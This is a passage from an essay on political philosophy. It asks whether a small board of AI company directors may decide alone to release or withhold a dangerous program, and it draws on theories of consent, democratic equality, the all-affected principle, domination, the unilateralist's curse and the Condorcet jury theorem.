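Christiano argues that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. They disagree about justice and make mistakes, so they can't all see that a policy is just, but they can all see that each of them has one vote. This argument is strongest for disagreements about values, such as how much danger to accept for a given benefit. It is weaker when people disagree about facts, such as whether a power grid has a 1 per cent or 0.3 per cent chance of failing, because voting doesn't change that chance.

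A legislature could avoid this problem by deciding how much risk is acceptable and leaving specialists to estimate the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the authority of courts and administrators may depend partly on how well they do their work, even when the legislature's authority depends on equal votes. If a legislature appointed the nine directors to such a role and could dismiss them, their authority would derive from the legislature's.

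But this authority, like the rainmaking company's, would cover only that legislature's own citizens, who make up a tenth of the people at risk. A national vote for the home-heavy list would give an equal say to everyone who gained from it and no say to the people who lost. To extend the argument across the border, the countries concerned would need to decide together, for instance through a treaty that each legislature approved.

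Christiano's argument shows that a body without a vote behind it lacks the special claim to obedience that comes from having treated everyone as an equal. Such a body might still have authority on other grounds, such as passing Raz's test or having people's consent.

### Terms that everyone could accept

John Rawls wanted a standard that took people's views seriously without giving each person a veto. According to his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is legitimate when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable and rational citizens "can endorse in the light of their common human reason". Citizens don't need to have actually endorsed them. Kant had earlier proposed a similar test for laws, based on whether everyone could have consented to them.

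The best argument for this test is that it separates good grounds for refusal from bad ones. A citizen who rejects a constitution because he wants to live off other people's taxes gets no veto, but if the constitution would force him to live by someone else's religion, people of any belief should take his complaint seriously.

Rawls meant the test for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so it doesn't apply to every sale of a program. The nine directors would instead have to defend the rule that lets them decide. Most people could accept a rule that lets companies sell what they like and makes them pay for the damage, but probably not if the damage could be 50,000 deaths.

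As with Estlund's "qualified" views, much depends on who counts as reasonable. If only people with fairly specific views count, they may well agree, but the theory leaves out everyone else. Including nearly everybody would leave little agreement. Rawls replied that people need to agree only on principles for society's basic institutions and can set their other disagreements aside.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is less neutral than it seems. Some people believe that a society should give people what they deserve, and others disagree. Whether the society follows this principle or leaves it out, some of its members will have to live under institutions that seem unjust to them.

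Later theorists have loosened the requirement. In one version, it is enough that reasonable people can agree on a decision, each for their own reasons. They could probably agree to oppose general release, some because of the 300 lives and others because they would never risk 50,000. But people abroad have good reason to reject the home-heavy list.

Another version requires agreement on the procedure. People who disagree about risk might all accept a published rule that sends licences to the places where the people at risk live, but they could hardly accept a list the directors drew up in private for undisclosed reasons. However, Rawls framed his principle for fellow citizens, so the directors could satisfy it as he stated it and still owe no justification to most of the people they endangered.

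### A say for everyone affected

In its simplest form, the *all-affected principle* is that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it, whatever country they live in, so citizens do not come first (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control.

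This fits the people abroad very well, but it is hard to work out who else it fits. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether the decision must actually affect someone or whether a probable or possible effect is enough.

If only the people a decision actually affects get a say, nobody can know whom to ask until the directors have decided and the results are in. For example, a village abroad might have no use for the program but lose its water supply if the program failed. The village would turn out to have had a claim to a say if the directors released the program and it failed, but not if they withheld it, since nothing would then happen to the village.

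Goodin argues in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that, to be consistent, the all-affected principle has to include everyone whom a decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then can't be used to draw the boundaries of democratic electorates, which is what people wanted it for. If people have a right to take part because their interests are at stake, it also isn't obvious why someone who might lose her life should get the same vote as someone who might lose a day's electricity.

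A more modest version of the principle is less vulnerable to these objections. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* treats the principle as a claim about who is entitled to inclusion, not as a plan for institutions, and bases that entitlement on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. The people who could die in a failure clearly qualify, as do those the program could save, but a rival firm that might lose some sales does not. Some cases in between will be doubtful, but we don't need to settle them to know that the directors should have asked the people in mortal danger.

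Goodin also saw an alternative to an enormous electorate, in which a group that can't include everyone it affects has its powers limited, partly by international law, to matters that concern its own members. The nine directors can't organise a worldwide vote, but they could ask the governments of the countries at risk. Failing that, they could at least avoid the list that makes people abroad less safe.

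### No time to ask

Sometimes there is no time to ask for permission. Locke defended acting without it in such cases, in the chapter on prerogative in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He argued that lawmakers can't foresee everything, so the executive may use its discretion for the good of society "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled", and may even act against the law. His example is a fire in a row of houses. The law forbids pulling down an innocent man's house, but the fire will spread to the others unless someone does.

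The argument for letting a few people decide for many is strongest when everyone affected would lose by waiting. After a plane crash, it would be absurd for a flight attendant to hold an election while the injured were dying. But nobody thinks she still has the right to give passengers orders once the ambulances have arrived.

Defenders of emergency power accept limits on it. There must be no time to ask the people affected, so a slow danger doesn't qualify. The decider must choose the measure that averts the danger with the least lasting effect. Similarly, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend certain rights in a public emergency only as far as the situation strictly requires. Someone other than the decider must review the measure soon afterwards. The decider must also hand the power back, as Locke's executive does when the legislature meets. Locke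 added that the people may limit the executive's prerogative by law.

The main worry is that people who claim there is an emergency usually gain power from the claim. A company could call any competitor's progress a crisis and immediately release its own product. The standard reply is to require early review, because people who expect an inspection have less to gain from exaggerating. Review is a weaker safeguard when the measure is irreversible, so the case for such a measure must be much stronger and show that waiting would cause even greater irreversible harm.

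The nine directors cannot claim a right to general release on grounds of necessity, because a danger of 1 per cent a year leaves them plenty of time to consult people, and they could never recall the copies. They may hold the program back for a while, because they can end the delay at any time. If the evenly spread list of firms is the best option, a six-week delay would lead to three or four more expected deaths, but it is worth accepting so that other people can check a decision that could kill 50,000.

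The answer would change if the directors learned that criminals had found a fault in grid software and would use it in two days. They could send the repair to every operator using the software, at home and abroad, without handing over the program that found the fault. They would have to tell the governments concerned at once and let someone else examine what they had done. Acting in this emergency would not give them any more right to choose the next 50 customers.

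### What the nine may do

Anyone who does the arithmetic gets the same ranking of the options, but the accounts differ on whether the nine directors may act on that ranking.

| Account | What the nine would need | May they settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Free agreement from the people whom a release would endanger | They may withhold, but not impose the danger |
| Normal justification thesis | Good evidence, open to the people at risk, that those people do better by leaving the decision to the nine | Yes, towards each person for whom this is true |
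| Democratic equality | A mandate from assemblies in which the people at risk have equal votes | No, unless those assemblies delegate the decision |
| Public justification | A rule for deciding that all reasonable people at risk could accept, extended beyond fellow citizens | Only if the rule allows it |
| All-affected principle | A real say for everyone with an essential interest at stake | No |
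| Necessity | No time to ask, the least lasting measure, early review and the return of the power | Yes, until others can decide |

On these figures, none of the six accounts gives the directors the right to choose general release on their own authority. All six, for different reasons, allow the directors to hold the program back briefly while they consult other people. On all six accounts, the home-heavy list also wrongs the people abroad outside a real emergency, even though it saves 30 lives a year in total. The evenly spread list saves as many and is much easier to defend, but only Raz's account comes close to allowing the directors to adopt it without consulting anyone else.

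The accounts differ most on whether the directors may withhold the program permanently. Consent theorists can allow it because the directors own the program, while a democrat might object that nine people have denied everyone else a benefit. That objection holds only if a company exercises power over people by declining to sell them something.

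## Whether a company that releases or withholds a product is ruling anyone

Declining to sell someone a program looks nothing like governing them. A shopkeeper who stops stocking umbrellas hasn't banned them, and nobody expects him to be elected before he makes that decision. If an AI company is in the shopkeeper's position, it needs neither consent nor a mandate, because those justify power over other people and the company is only offering a product at a price.

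### Why a sale might need no mandate

A government can fine or imprison people who disobey it, but a company can only make an offer. If either the customer or the company declines, the customer is where she was before. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that this holds even between employers and employees. On their view, an employer who dismisses a typist is like a shopper who changes grocers, and has no more power over the typist than the shopper has over the grocer.

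Townhall describes the free market as "a different form of democracy", in which buyers tell people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos which improvements they want. The comparison has some merit. A company whose new model is worse than its rival's can lose customers within weeks, whereas voters who regret a law usually have to wait for the next election. Unlike voters, buyers who disagree can also each get what they want.

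In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment, rests on weak grounds because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimation. A vote is a way of justifying power to the people under it, so it has nothing to justify where there is no such power. Himmelreich also objects that public participation would duplicate existing governance structures, create moral problems of its own, and be the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. He adds that the resources it requires would lead to further injustices. For example, if consultations about chatbots took three evenings a week, the organisers would probably hear more from retired lawyers than from nurses on night shifts.

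Another worry is that few inventions would be approved if people voted on them. People can picture the job they might lose to a new machine more easily than the uses they might find for it, and some of those who would benefit most are too young to vote. Requiring several approvals makes this worse. If ten countries had to approve each product, and each independently approved 90 per cent of products, only about 35 per cent would be approved by all ten. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises what he calls "homogenizing democracy", the practice of looking for the majority's true values and then pushing minorities to go along with them. A majority that disliked a harmless invention could deny it to the few people who wanted it.

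These are good reasons not to hold a referendum on every product. But a legislature can vote once on a general rule, such as a ban on selling untested medicines, and companies can then develop thousands of medicines without another vote. Himmelreich and *Power to the People?* (2022) both give government a role in decisions about AI. Himmelreich concludes that we should democratise AI by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. The paper, which supports public participation in AI, accepts that democratic institutions and laws are better at settling some norms.

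Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that Himmelreich mainly treats democracy as competitive elections or adding up votes. His objections therefore apply less clearly to a panel of randomly chosen citizens who study a question together and then make recommendations. Lin also asks whether companies would follow such recommendations only when they suited the companies' own plans. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

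### Risks to people who never bought anything

An offer leaves a person's situation unchanged only if she can refuse it. If a company sells a program that criminals can use to break into hospital systems, patients bear the risk even if they buy nothing from the company.

As defenders of the market can point out, a company has some reason to be careful because courts will make it pay for the damage it causes. But compensation can't help people who died, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a twentieth of their losses, so a company that considers only its own money will treat the danger as a twentieth of its real size.

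Imposing a risk on people is not the same as ruling them. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and a factory that poisons a stream wrongs the people downstream but does not govern them. We accept driving partly because the risk to each pedestrian is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and a legislature sets the speed limits. A company comes much closer to ruling people when it decides, in place of a legislature, how much danger a whole population must live with.

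This reply therefore covers releases that could seriously harm large numbers of outsiders. Owners would still decide the price, the design and nearly every ordinary feature. They may even make the product worse, because the people affected can stop buying it.

### Power over what people know and do

A company can also have power over people without giving them orders. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) defines having power over someone as being able to significantly affect her interests, her options, or her beliefs and desires when she can't do the same in return. For example, a company that sets its image generator to refuse pictures of celebrities removes an option from millions of users, who have no way to appeal.

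This definition seems too broad, since it might give a bestselling novelist power over her readers. Lazar accepts that power is everywhere and isn't necessarily bad. How much power matters depends on how large and robust its effects are (including any risks), how much of a person's life it reaches, and how many people are subject to it. Small effects on many people can add up. If a country's voters are evenly divided, a company that makes each of them a fraction of a per cent more likely to support one side has hardly any power over any single voter, but it may decide the election.

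Lazar argues that power over others is open to objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when its holders use it well. Good results might outweigh these objections, but they don't fully answer them. They are fully answered only if the right people use the power, in the right way and for the right ends.

Lazar's main example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps that could trace an infected person's contacts. To work properly on Android phones and iPhones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. A central database of contacts would have helped human contact tracers, with some loss of privacy. The two companies chose a decentralised protocol that couldn't help the tracers. Lazar argues that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the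 decision, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

Defenders could say the companies were protecting people from their own governments, and plenty of customers were probably glad of it. But a customer who preferred central tracing had almost no other phone to buy, and an elected government that preferred it couldn't get it either, so both depended on the companies in a way that nobody depends on the umbrella shop.

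Lazar thinks that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more it matters that the authority to govern it comes from them. His argument therefore covers what a dominant search engine ranks first or what a widely used AI assistant refuses to discuss, but the owners of a niche program with a dozen good substitutes can do as they like. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes a similar position on automated decisions about jobs, education and pretrial detention. On its account, private power over such things needs legitimation for many of the same reasons as state power, but the right method depends on the type of power and how burdensome the process is. A lender, for instance, might only have to give reasons and hear appeals.

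### The kind master

On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a company's good behaviour may not be enough to keep people free. He gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave does what he likes, but only because his master lets him, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this exposure to someone else's unchecked will "domination", and says it makes the slave unfree.

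Suppose a hospital has reorganised its emergency department around one company's AI model. The company has always been generous, but the contract lets it cut the hospital off at any time. Even if the company never makes a threat, the doctors may start to avoid anything that could annoy it, such as publishing a study of the model's mistakes.

A strong stranger could knock you down in the street but doesn't dominate you, because the law checks him. A second supplier, a notice period and a court could check the company in a similar way. People who are dominated have a claim to checks like these, but not necessarily to a vote. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, draw on Pettit to argue that outsiders should be able to challenge company decisions that don't track the public interest. This requires that people can organise and get independent information,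 and that no single body holds all the power. They think some decisions should be more open to challenge than others. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, wants developers to design AI deliberately for non-domination, taking account of regulation and the political economy around it.

On this view, the owners may keep choosing what to make and whom to sell it to, as long as the people who depend on their products can challenge those choices or go elsewhere. The exception is a release that nobody can reverse, because a challenge afterwards comes too late.

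### Orders inside the company

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) argues that companies govern their workers. Employers tell workers what to wear and search their bags at closing time, which a shopper can't do to her grocer. Anderson calls a government private when it can give people orders and punish them for disobeying, but treats its decisions as none of their business. She argues that workers' freedom to resign doesn't change this, just as Italians' freedom to emigrate didn't make Mussolini any less of a dictator.

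Anderson's argument applies mainly to employees. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have to choose between helping to release it and losing her job. That gives her a strong claim to a say in the company's decisions, but it doesn't show that the company governs people who don't work there.

The argument applies more naturally to users when a company writes rules for them and punishes those who break them, as social media companies do. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such procedures can legitimate how a platform moderates speech, but not its having that power at all. He is writing about perceived legitimacy, but the same gap exists for the moral right to decide, since a fair procedure doesn't establish that the company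 had that right.

### Published principles and missing publics

Companies often respond to criticism of their power by becoming more open about how they use it. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, think this can do some good, and that a company could become an "agent of democracy" by strengthening values such as accountability and transparency in its own decisions. But a "democratic agent" decides on behalf of other people because they have authorised it to, either directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their governments appoint the European Commission.

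AI companies have other kinds of authority. People trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and their market position lets them influence economic and political decisions. Neither kind of authority comes from the people affected. Erman and Furendal conclude that companies can improve global AI governance in many ways without reducing its democratic deficit.

Governments could authorise companies, as they authorised the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private organisation, to monitor how humanitarian law is implemented under the Geneva Conventions. Erman and Furendal reply that such mandates typically go to organisations whose mission is a widely shared moral goal, and that companies are very unlikely to get one. That prediction seems right, but a treaty could still give a company derived authority over some narrow task. Their argument is also about who makes the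 rules for AI, so it applies to a product decision only when that decision works as a rule for everyone, as Google and Apple's did.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it intends its model Claude to have. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Gilad Abiri (2026) calls it the most sophisticated corporate document on AI governance ever published, but argues that publishing principles doesn't make a company accountable to the people those principles govern. The constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that use Claude in their products, and the businesses' instructions above those of individual users. Claude operates in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. Abiri says AI governance has a "political community deficit" because no democratic body has the authority to decide on the principles.

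A company's defenders can reply that somebody has to write the principles, and that a newspaper doesn't ask its readers to ratify its style guide. This reply is good for a product that people can easily ignore, but much weaker if a model becomes the main way people learn how to vote or where to get vaccinated. Abiri's argument therefore depends on showing that the principles govern people, which Lazar tries to show. A grading scheme in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) depends on the same point. It gives a failing grade for legitimacy to arrangements that have no democratic authorization but exercise "quasi-governmental authority", and a company's defenders dispute that it exercises such authority.

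Abiri also discusses a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri concludes that democratic input works, and criticises Anthropic for leaving the experiment out of its 2026 constitution.

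The experiment shows that a company can train a good model on principles the public wrote. But even if Anthropic had adopted every principle, it would still have lacked the authorisation Abiri wants, because the participants were all American and the company was free to ignore them. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri proposes that the public take part directly in drafting the principles that govern AI training, and that public institutions hold the final authority.

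### Is withholding a way of ruling people?

Releasing a product can make strangers worse off than if the company had never existed, while withholding it usually leaves them as they were. Under consent theory, the nine directors may therefore keep their program in a safe, and it would be odd to say that they ruled anyone by doing so.

Releasing a technology gives everyone access to it, which some people consider more democratic than withholding it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes access to AI from a say in how society governs it, and argues that having a say takes precedence when a democratic process would choose to limit access. One of its examples is an AI tool that people could easily repurpose to discover toxins for chemical weapons. A company that published the tool would let everyone use it without giving anyone a say in whether their neighbours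 should have it. The paper mentions staged release as a more cautious option.

But withholding a product can also do harm, especially when a company withholds it from only some people. Suppose a company has a program that recognises forged voices on the telephone, and swindlers make 1,000 successful calls a day, 50 in each of 20 countries. If the company sells the program to phone networks in five countries, and the swindlers all move on to the other 15, each of those 15 will have about 67 successful calls a day, a third more than if the company had sold the program to nobody. The company has imposed a risk on outsiders, as it might have by releasing something dangerous.

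A company can also leave people defenceless against a danger it created, for example by selling a program that forges voices while keeping the detector to itself. And if it withdraws its model from a hospital that has already scrapped its old system, the hospital is left with neither. In these cases withholding is as much an exercise of power as deploying. The two differ most when nobody has come to rely on the product and the company neither releases it nor uses it itself.

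### When an owner may no longer refuse

The law has long limited some owners' right to turn people away. Under English common law, innkeepers and common carriers (who transport goods or passengers for the public) had to serve anyone who would pay a reasonable price, if they had room. A traveller who arrived at night might have nowhere else to go, and the innkeeper had hung out a sign inviting the public in.

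The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), when it upheld a state law that capped the prices that Chicago's grain warehouses could charge. Nine firms controlled the warehouses, and an enormous amount of grain passed through them on its way east. The Court held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control while they continue that use, though they are free to stop.

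By this reasoning, a company that has never offered its model to anyone is like someone who never opened an inn, while a company that turns some customers away is more like an innkeeper who rents rooms only to his friends. But even a common carrier could refuse dangerous goods, so a restricted release is easier to defend if the company decides who gets the model based on the danger rather than on friendship.

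A patent can be subject to compulsory licensing even if its owner has never sold anything. A patent is a power the state gives an inventor to stop other people from making the invention, even if they later think of it themselves, so the state can reasonably attach conditions to it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property allows a government to license a patented invention without the owner's permission. The applicant must normally have tried to get a licence on reasonable terms first, although the government can waive this in an emergency. The owner is entitled to adequate payment and an independent review. Brazil used this power in 2007 for the HIV drug efavirenz, after it failed to agree a price with Merck. A public authority, rather than the patients, decided that Merck no longer had the right to refuse.

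Compulsory licensing would do less for AI, because companies usually protect a model by keeping its weights secret. Permission to copy a model is useless without the weights, so a government would have to make the company hand them over. That is a much greater intrusion than licensing a patent, and if the model were dangerous, sharing the weights would create the risk that withholding was meant to avoid. A government could more easily justify ordering the company to provide a service, such as checking hospitals' systems for faults, while the model stays on the company's computers.

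## Whether small unaccountable groups decide worse

A company that exposes a whole population to danger may claim the right to do so because it decides well. Some accounts of legitimacy allow for that claim. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, for example, people should defer to someone else's decision if doing so would help them act better on their own reasons. Anyone who holds such an account needs to know whether small groups that answer to nobody decide worse than larger or more accountable ones.

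There have been too few big decisions about AI to show statistically whether small unaccountable groups decide worse. The available evidence consists of mathematical models, which derive results from assumptions about error, and statistics about governments that went to war.

### Five companies that can each act alone

Suppose five companies have each worked out how to make the same powerful program, and any of them could publish it. The true value of publishing is −1 on an arbitrary scale, meaning it would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this. Each company's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. Every company wants what is best for everyone, and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

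A company makes the wrong decision if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The program stays unpublished only if all five companies hold back. The chance of that is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so at least one company publishes about 58 per cent of the time. If the five voted and kept to the result, the program would be published only if at least three were wrong, which happens about 3 per cent of the time.

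Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. The curse can arise without greed, recklessness or bias in the individual estimates, because whoever has the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. By the same formula, the chance of a wrongful release is about 82 per cent with ten companies and 97 per cent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but only one had to, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

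This isn't an argument against small groups as such. If only one of the five companies could make the program, the chance of a wrongful release would be 16 per cent, even though nobody had elected that company. The paper also considers a rule that the tallest person decides for everyone. That would lift the curse but wouldn't prevent the tallest person's own mistakes. A law that gave the decision to a single regulator would work the same way. National laws don't help much if companies in other countries can publish the program, because the outcome then depends on the most permissive country.

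Companies could also protect against the curse without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Suppose the true values of such programs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the companies know this. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four companies should then publish only if its estimate is above 1. For a program worth −1, this lowers the chance that somebody publishes from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Some good programs also stay unpublished, but not many. For a program worth +1, the chance falls from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

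The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly think the unilateralist's curse affects any set of agents. That seems right, since careful enough agents can avoid most of it. But the calculation this takes requires a company to know roughly how many others could publish and how good their estimates are. It also assumes that the company cares only about the common good. A real company has a product to sell, which gives it a strong incentive to believe its own estimate is the accurate one.

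A vote requires deciding who gets to take part. Bostrom and colleagues mainly discuss votes among the people able to act, who are usually easy to identify. But they point out that some people lack the ability only because they thought the technology was a bad idea and never developed it. If the leading AI companies voted on whether to release a dangerous kind of model, everyone who had refused to build one would be left out, and the result would lean towards release. They also suggest that it might be morally better to include everyone affected, but leave this open.

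The main objection to the principle of conformity, which tells people to avoid acting alone in these situations, is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that such unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse brought dissent closer to the right level. Neither reply shows that Ellsberg should have kept quiet. A wider vote might well have supported him, since the public had an interest in the papers that his colleagues didn't share.

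### When anyone can say no

The curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a decision. Suppose the program is worth +1, but all five companies must agree before anyone may publish it. Each company wrongly objects about 16 per cent of the time, so at least one wrongly blocks it about 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess did not, so he had to stay.

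| Who decides | Chance of releasing a program worth −1 | Chance of blocking a program worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five may release it | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| Any one of five may block it | 0.01% | 58% |

The table doesn't show which rule is best when the harms and benefits differ in size. If a wrongful release could kill millions and a wrongful refusal would only delay a useful product, giving each company a veto could be better than a majority vote. The UN Security Council similarly lets any of its five permanent members veto a resolution, and they have often said they did so for the common good.

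An AI company that withholds its own model can block the technology only if nobody else can make it. Early in 2026, several companies could make models of about the same ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5.3 Codex from OpenAI both came out on 5 February, with scores of about 155 and 156. Google and Meta both released models with scores between 155 and 157 within the next nine weeks. If any one of these companies had withheld its model, customers would still have had something similar by spring.

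In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights are published, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model's score was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months.

The real lag may be longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also can't score unreleased models, and those matter most here. Rivals may also find a secret model harder to imitate because they can't study its answers.

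Estimates for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting faults in software, are similar. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag for earlier models was six to ten months. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October.

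On these figures, the effects of withholding a model usually last several months, whereas publishing its weights is irreversible. Those months can still matter a great deal, because they may give hospitals time to repair many of the faults that a model has found, though few legislatures could pass a law that quickly. But a company can't justify withholding a model by claiming that this will keep everyone safe permanently.

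The short lag is also the usual excuse for releasing a dangerous model, since someone else will soon release one anyway. This excuse is better for the last company to release than for the first. If all five companies reason this way, each will release its model because it expects the others to, even if all five think nobody should.

### Nine voters and one report

Majority voting worked well for the five companies because they made their mistakes independently. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of nine will be right about 73 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

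The theorem also gives some support for relying on experts. One expert who is right 80 per cent of the time does better than the nine voters, though not as well as the 101. If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes a correct majority less likely. Nine voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only about 27 per cent of the time.

In practice, voters often make the same mistakes. Suppose that, on half of all questions, everyone relies on the same laboratory report, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority of the nine voters is then right about 67 per cent of the time instead of 73. Adding more voters can't raise the figure above 80 per cent, because everyone who relies on the report is wrong whenever it is. If everyone relied on the same report for every question, the whole electorate would be right no more often than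 one person.

Adding six directors to a company board would do little to improve its decisions if all the directors relied on the same staff report. A large electorate can have the same problem if most voters get their information from the same broadcaster. Five people with different training and separate sources of information may make better decisions than either such a board or such an electorate.

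Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also remove the benefit of voting. If all five companies rely on the same estimate, the chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful program falls from 58 per cent to 16 per cent, but the chance that a majority votes to publish it rises from 3 per cent to 16 per cent. Voting would help only if the companies evaluated the program separately.

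The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, so it applies more clearly to how likely a blackout is than to how much blackout risk people should accept.

### People who pay for a war

In the models, everybody wants the best outcome and misses it only by mistake. Immanuel Kant was more concerned with rulers who don't suffer the consequences of their decisions. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that citizens would hesitate to consent to a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting trips, so he can start a war for trivial reasons.

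Kant wanted a republic with representatives and an executive separate from the legislature, not a popular vote on everything. He thought direct democracy was a form of despotism. His argument also works only to the extent that the people who consent to a war are the ones who bear its burdens. Citizens who can hire foreign soldiers, or start a war whose victims all live abroad, have much less reason to hesitate.

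Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed a more general theory of leaders' incentives in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, these incentives depend on the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who has $1 billion to spend and depends on 50 generals can buy their loyalty with $20 million each. A leader with the same budget who depends on 10 million voters could give each of them only $100, so she does better to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as roads and security. A lost war harms everyone, so on this theory she should choose her wars more carefully than the dictator and try harder to win them. The dictator can survive a defeat as long as he keeps paying his generals.

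To test the theory, they scored the size of each country's coalition from 0 to 1. A country got a quarter point each for having a civilian government, choosing its executive competitively, opening that post to more than a hereditary few, and having competitive political participation. This score measures coalition size only indirectly, and it overlaps heavily with democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original tests had controlled for democracy in a way that biased the results. Morrow and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their method, ran new tests, and reported that coalition size still had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Most of these outcomes had nothing to do with war, so the new tests support the general theory better than they support its claims about how carefully leaders choose their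 wars.

### Winning the wars they start

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied the choice of wars more directly in *Democracies at War* (2002). Using data on wars between states since 1816, they compared how countries with different political institutions fared in the wars they started. Democracies won about 93 per cent of these wars, compared with about 60 per cent for dictatorships and 58 per cent for regimes in between. They attributed this partly to elections, because leaders whom voters can remove for losing a war start only those they expect to win, and partly to open debate, which helps leaders judge their chances.

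Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, challenged both the statistics and the explanation. The original comparison left out wars that ended in a draw. When Downes included them, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether they had started the war or been attacked. A few cases can make this much difference because democracies have started so few wars. For instance, adding three draws to a record of 14 wins in 15 wars lowers the success rate from 93 to 78 per cent.

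One of the omitted draws was the Vietnam War. According to Downes, Lyndon Johnson's top officials knew that escalation would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate, but escalated anyway. Johnson believed withdrawing would provoke a backlash and destroy his domestic programme. If Downes is right, fear of the public made Johnson more willing to fight a war he didn't expect to win.

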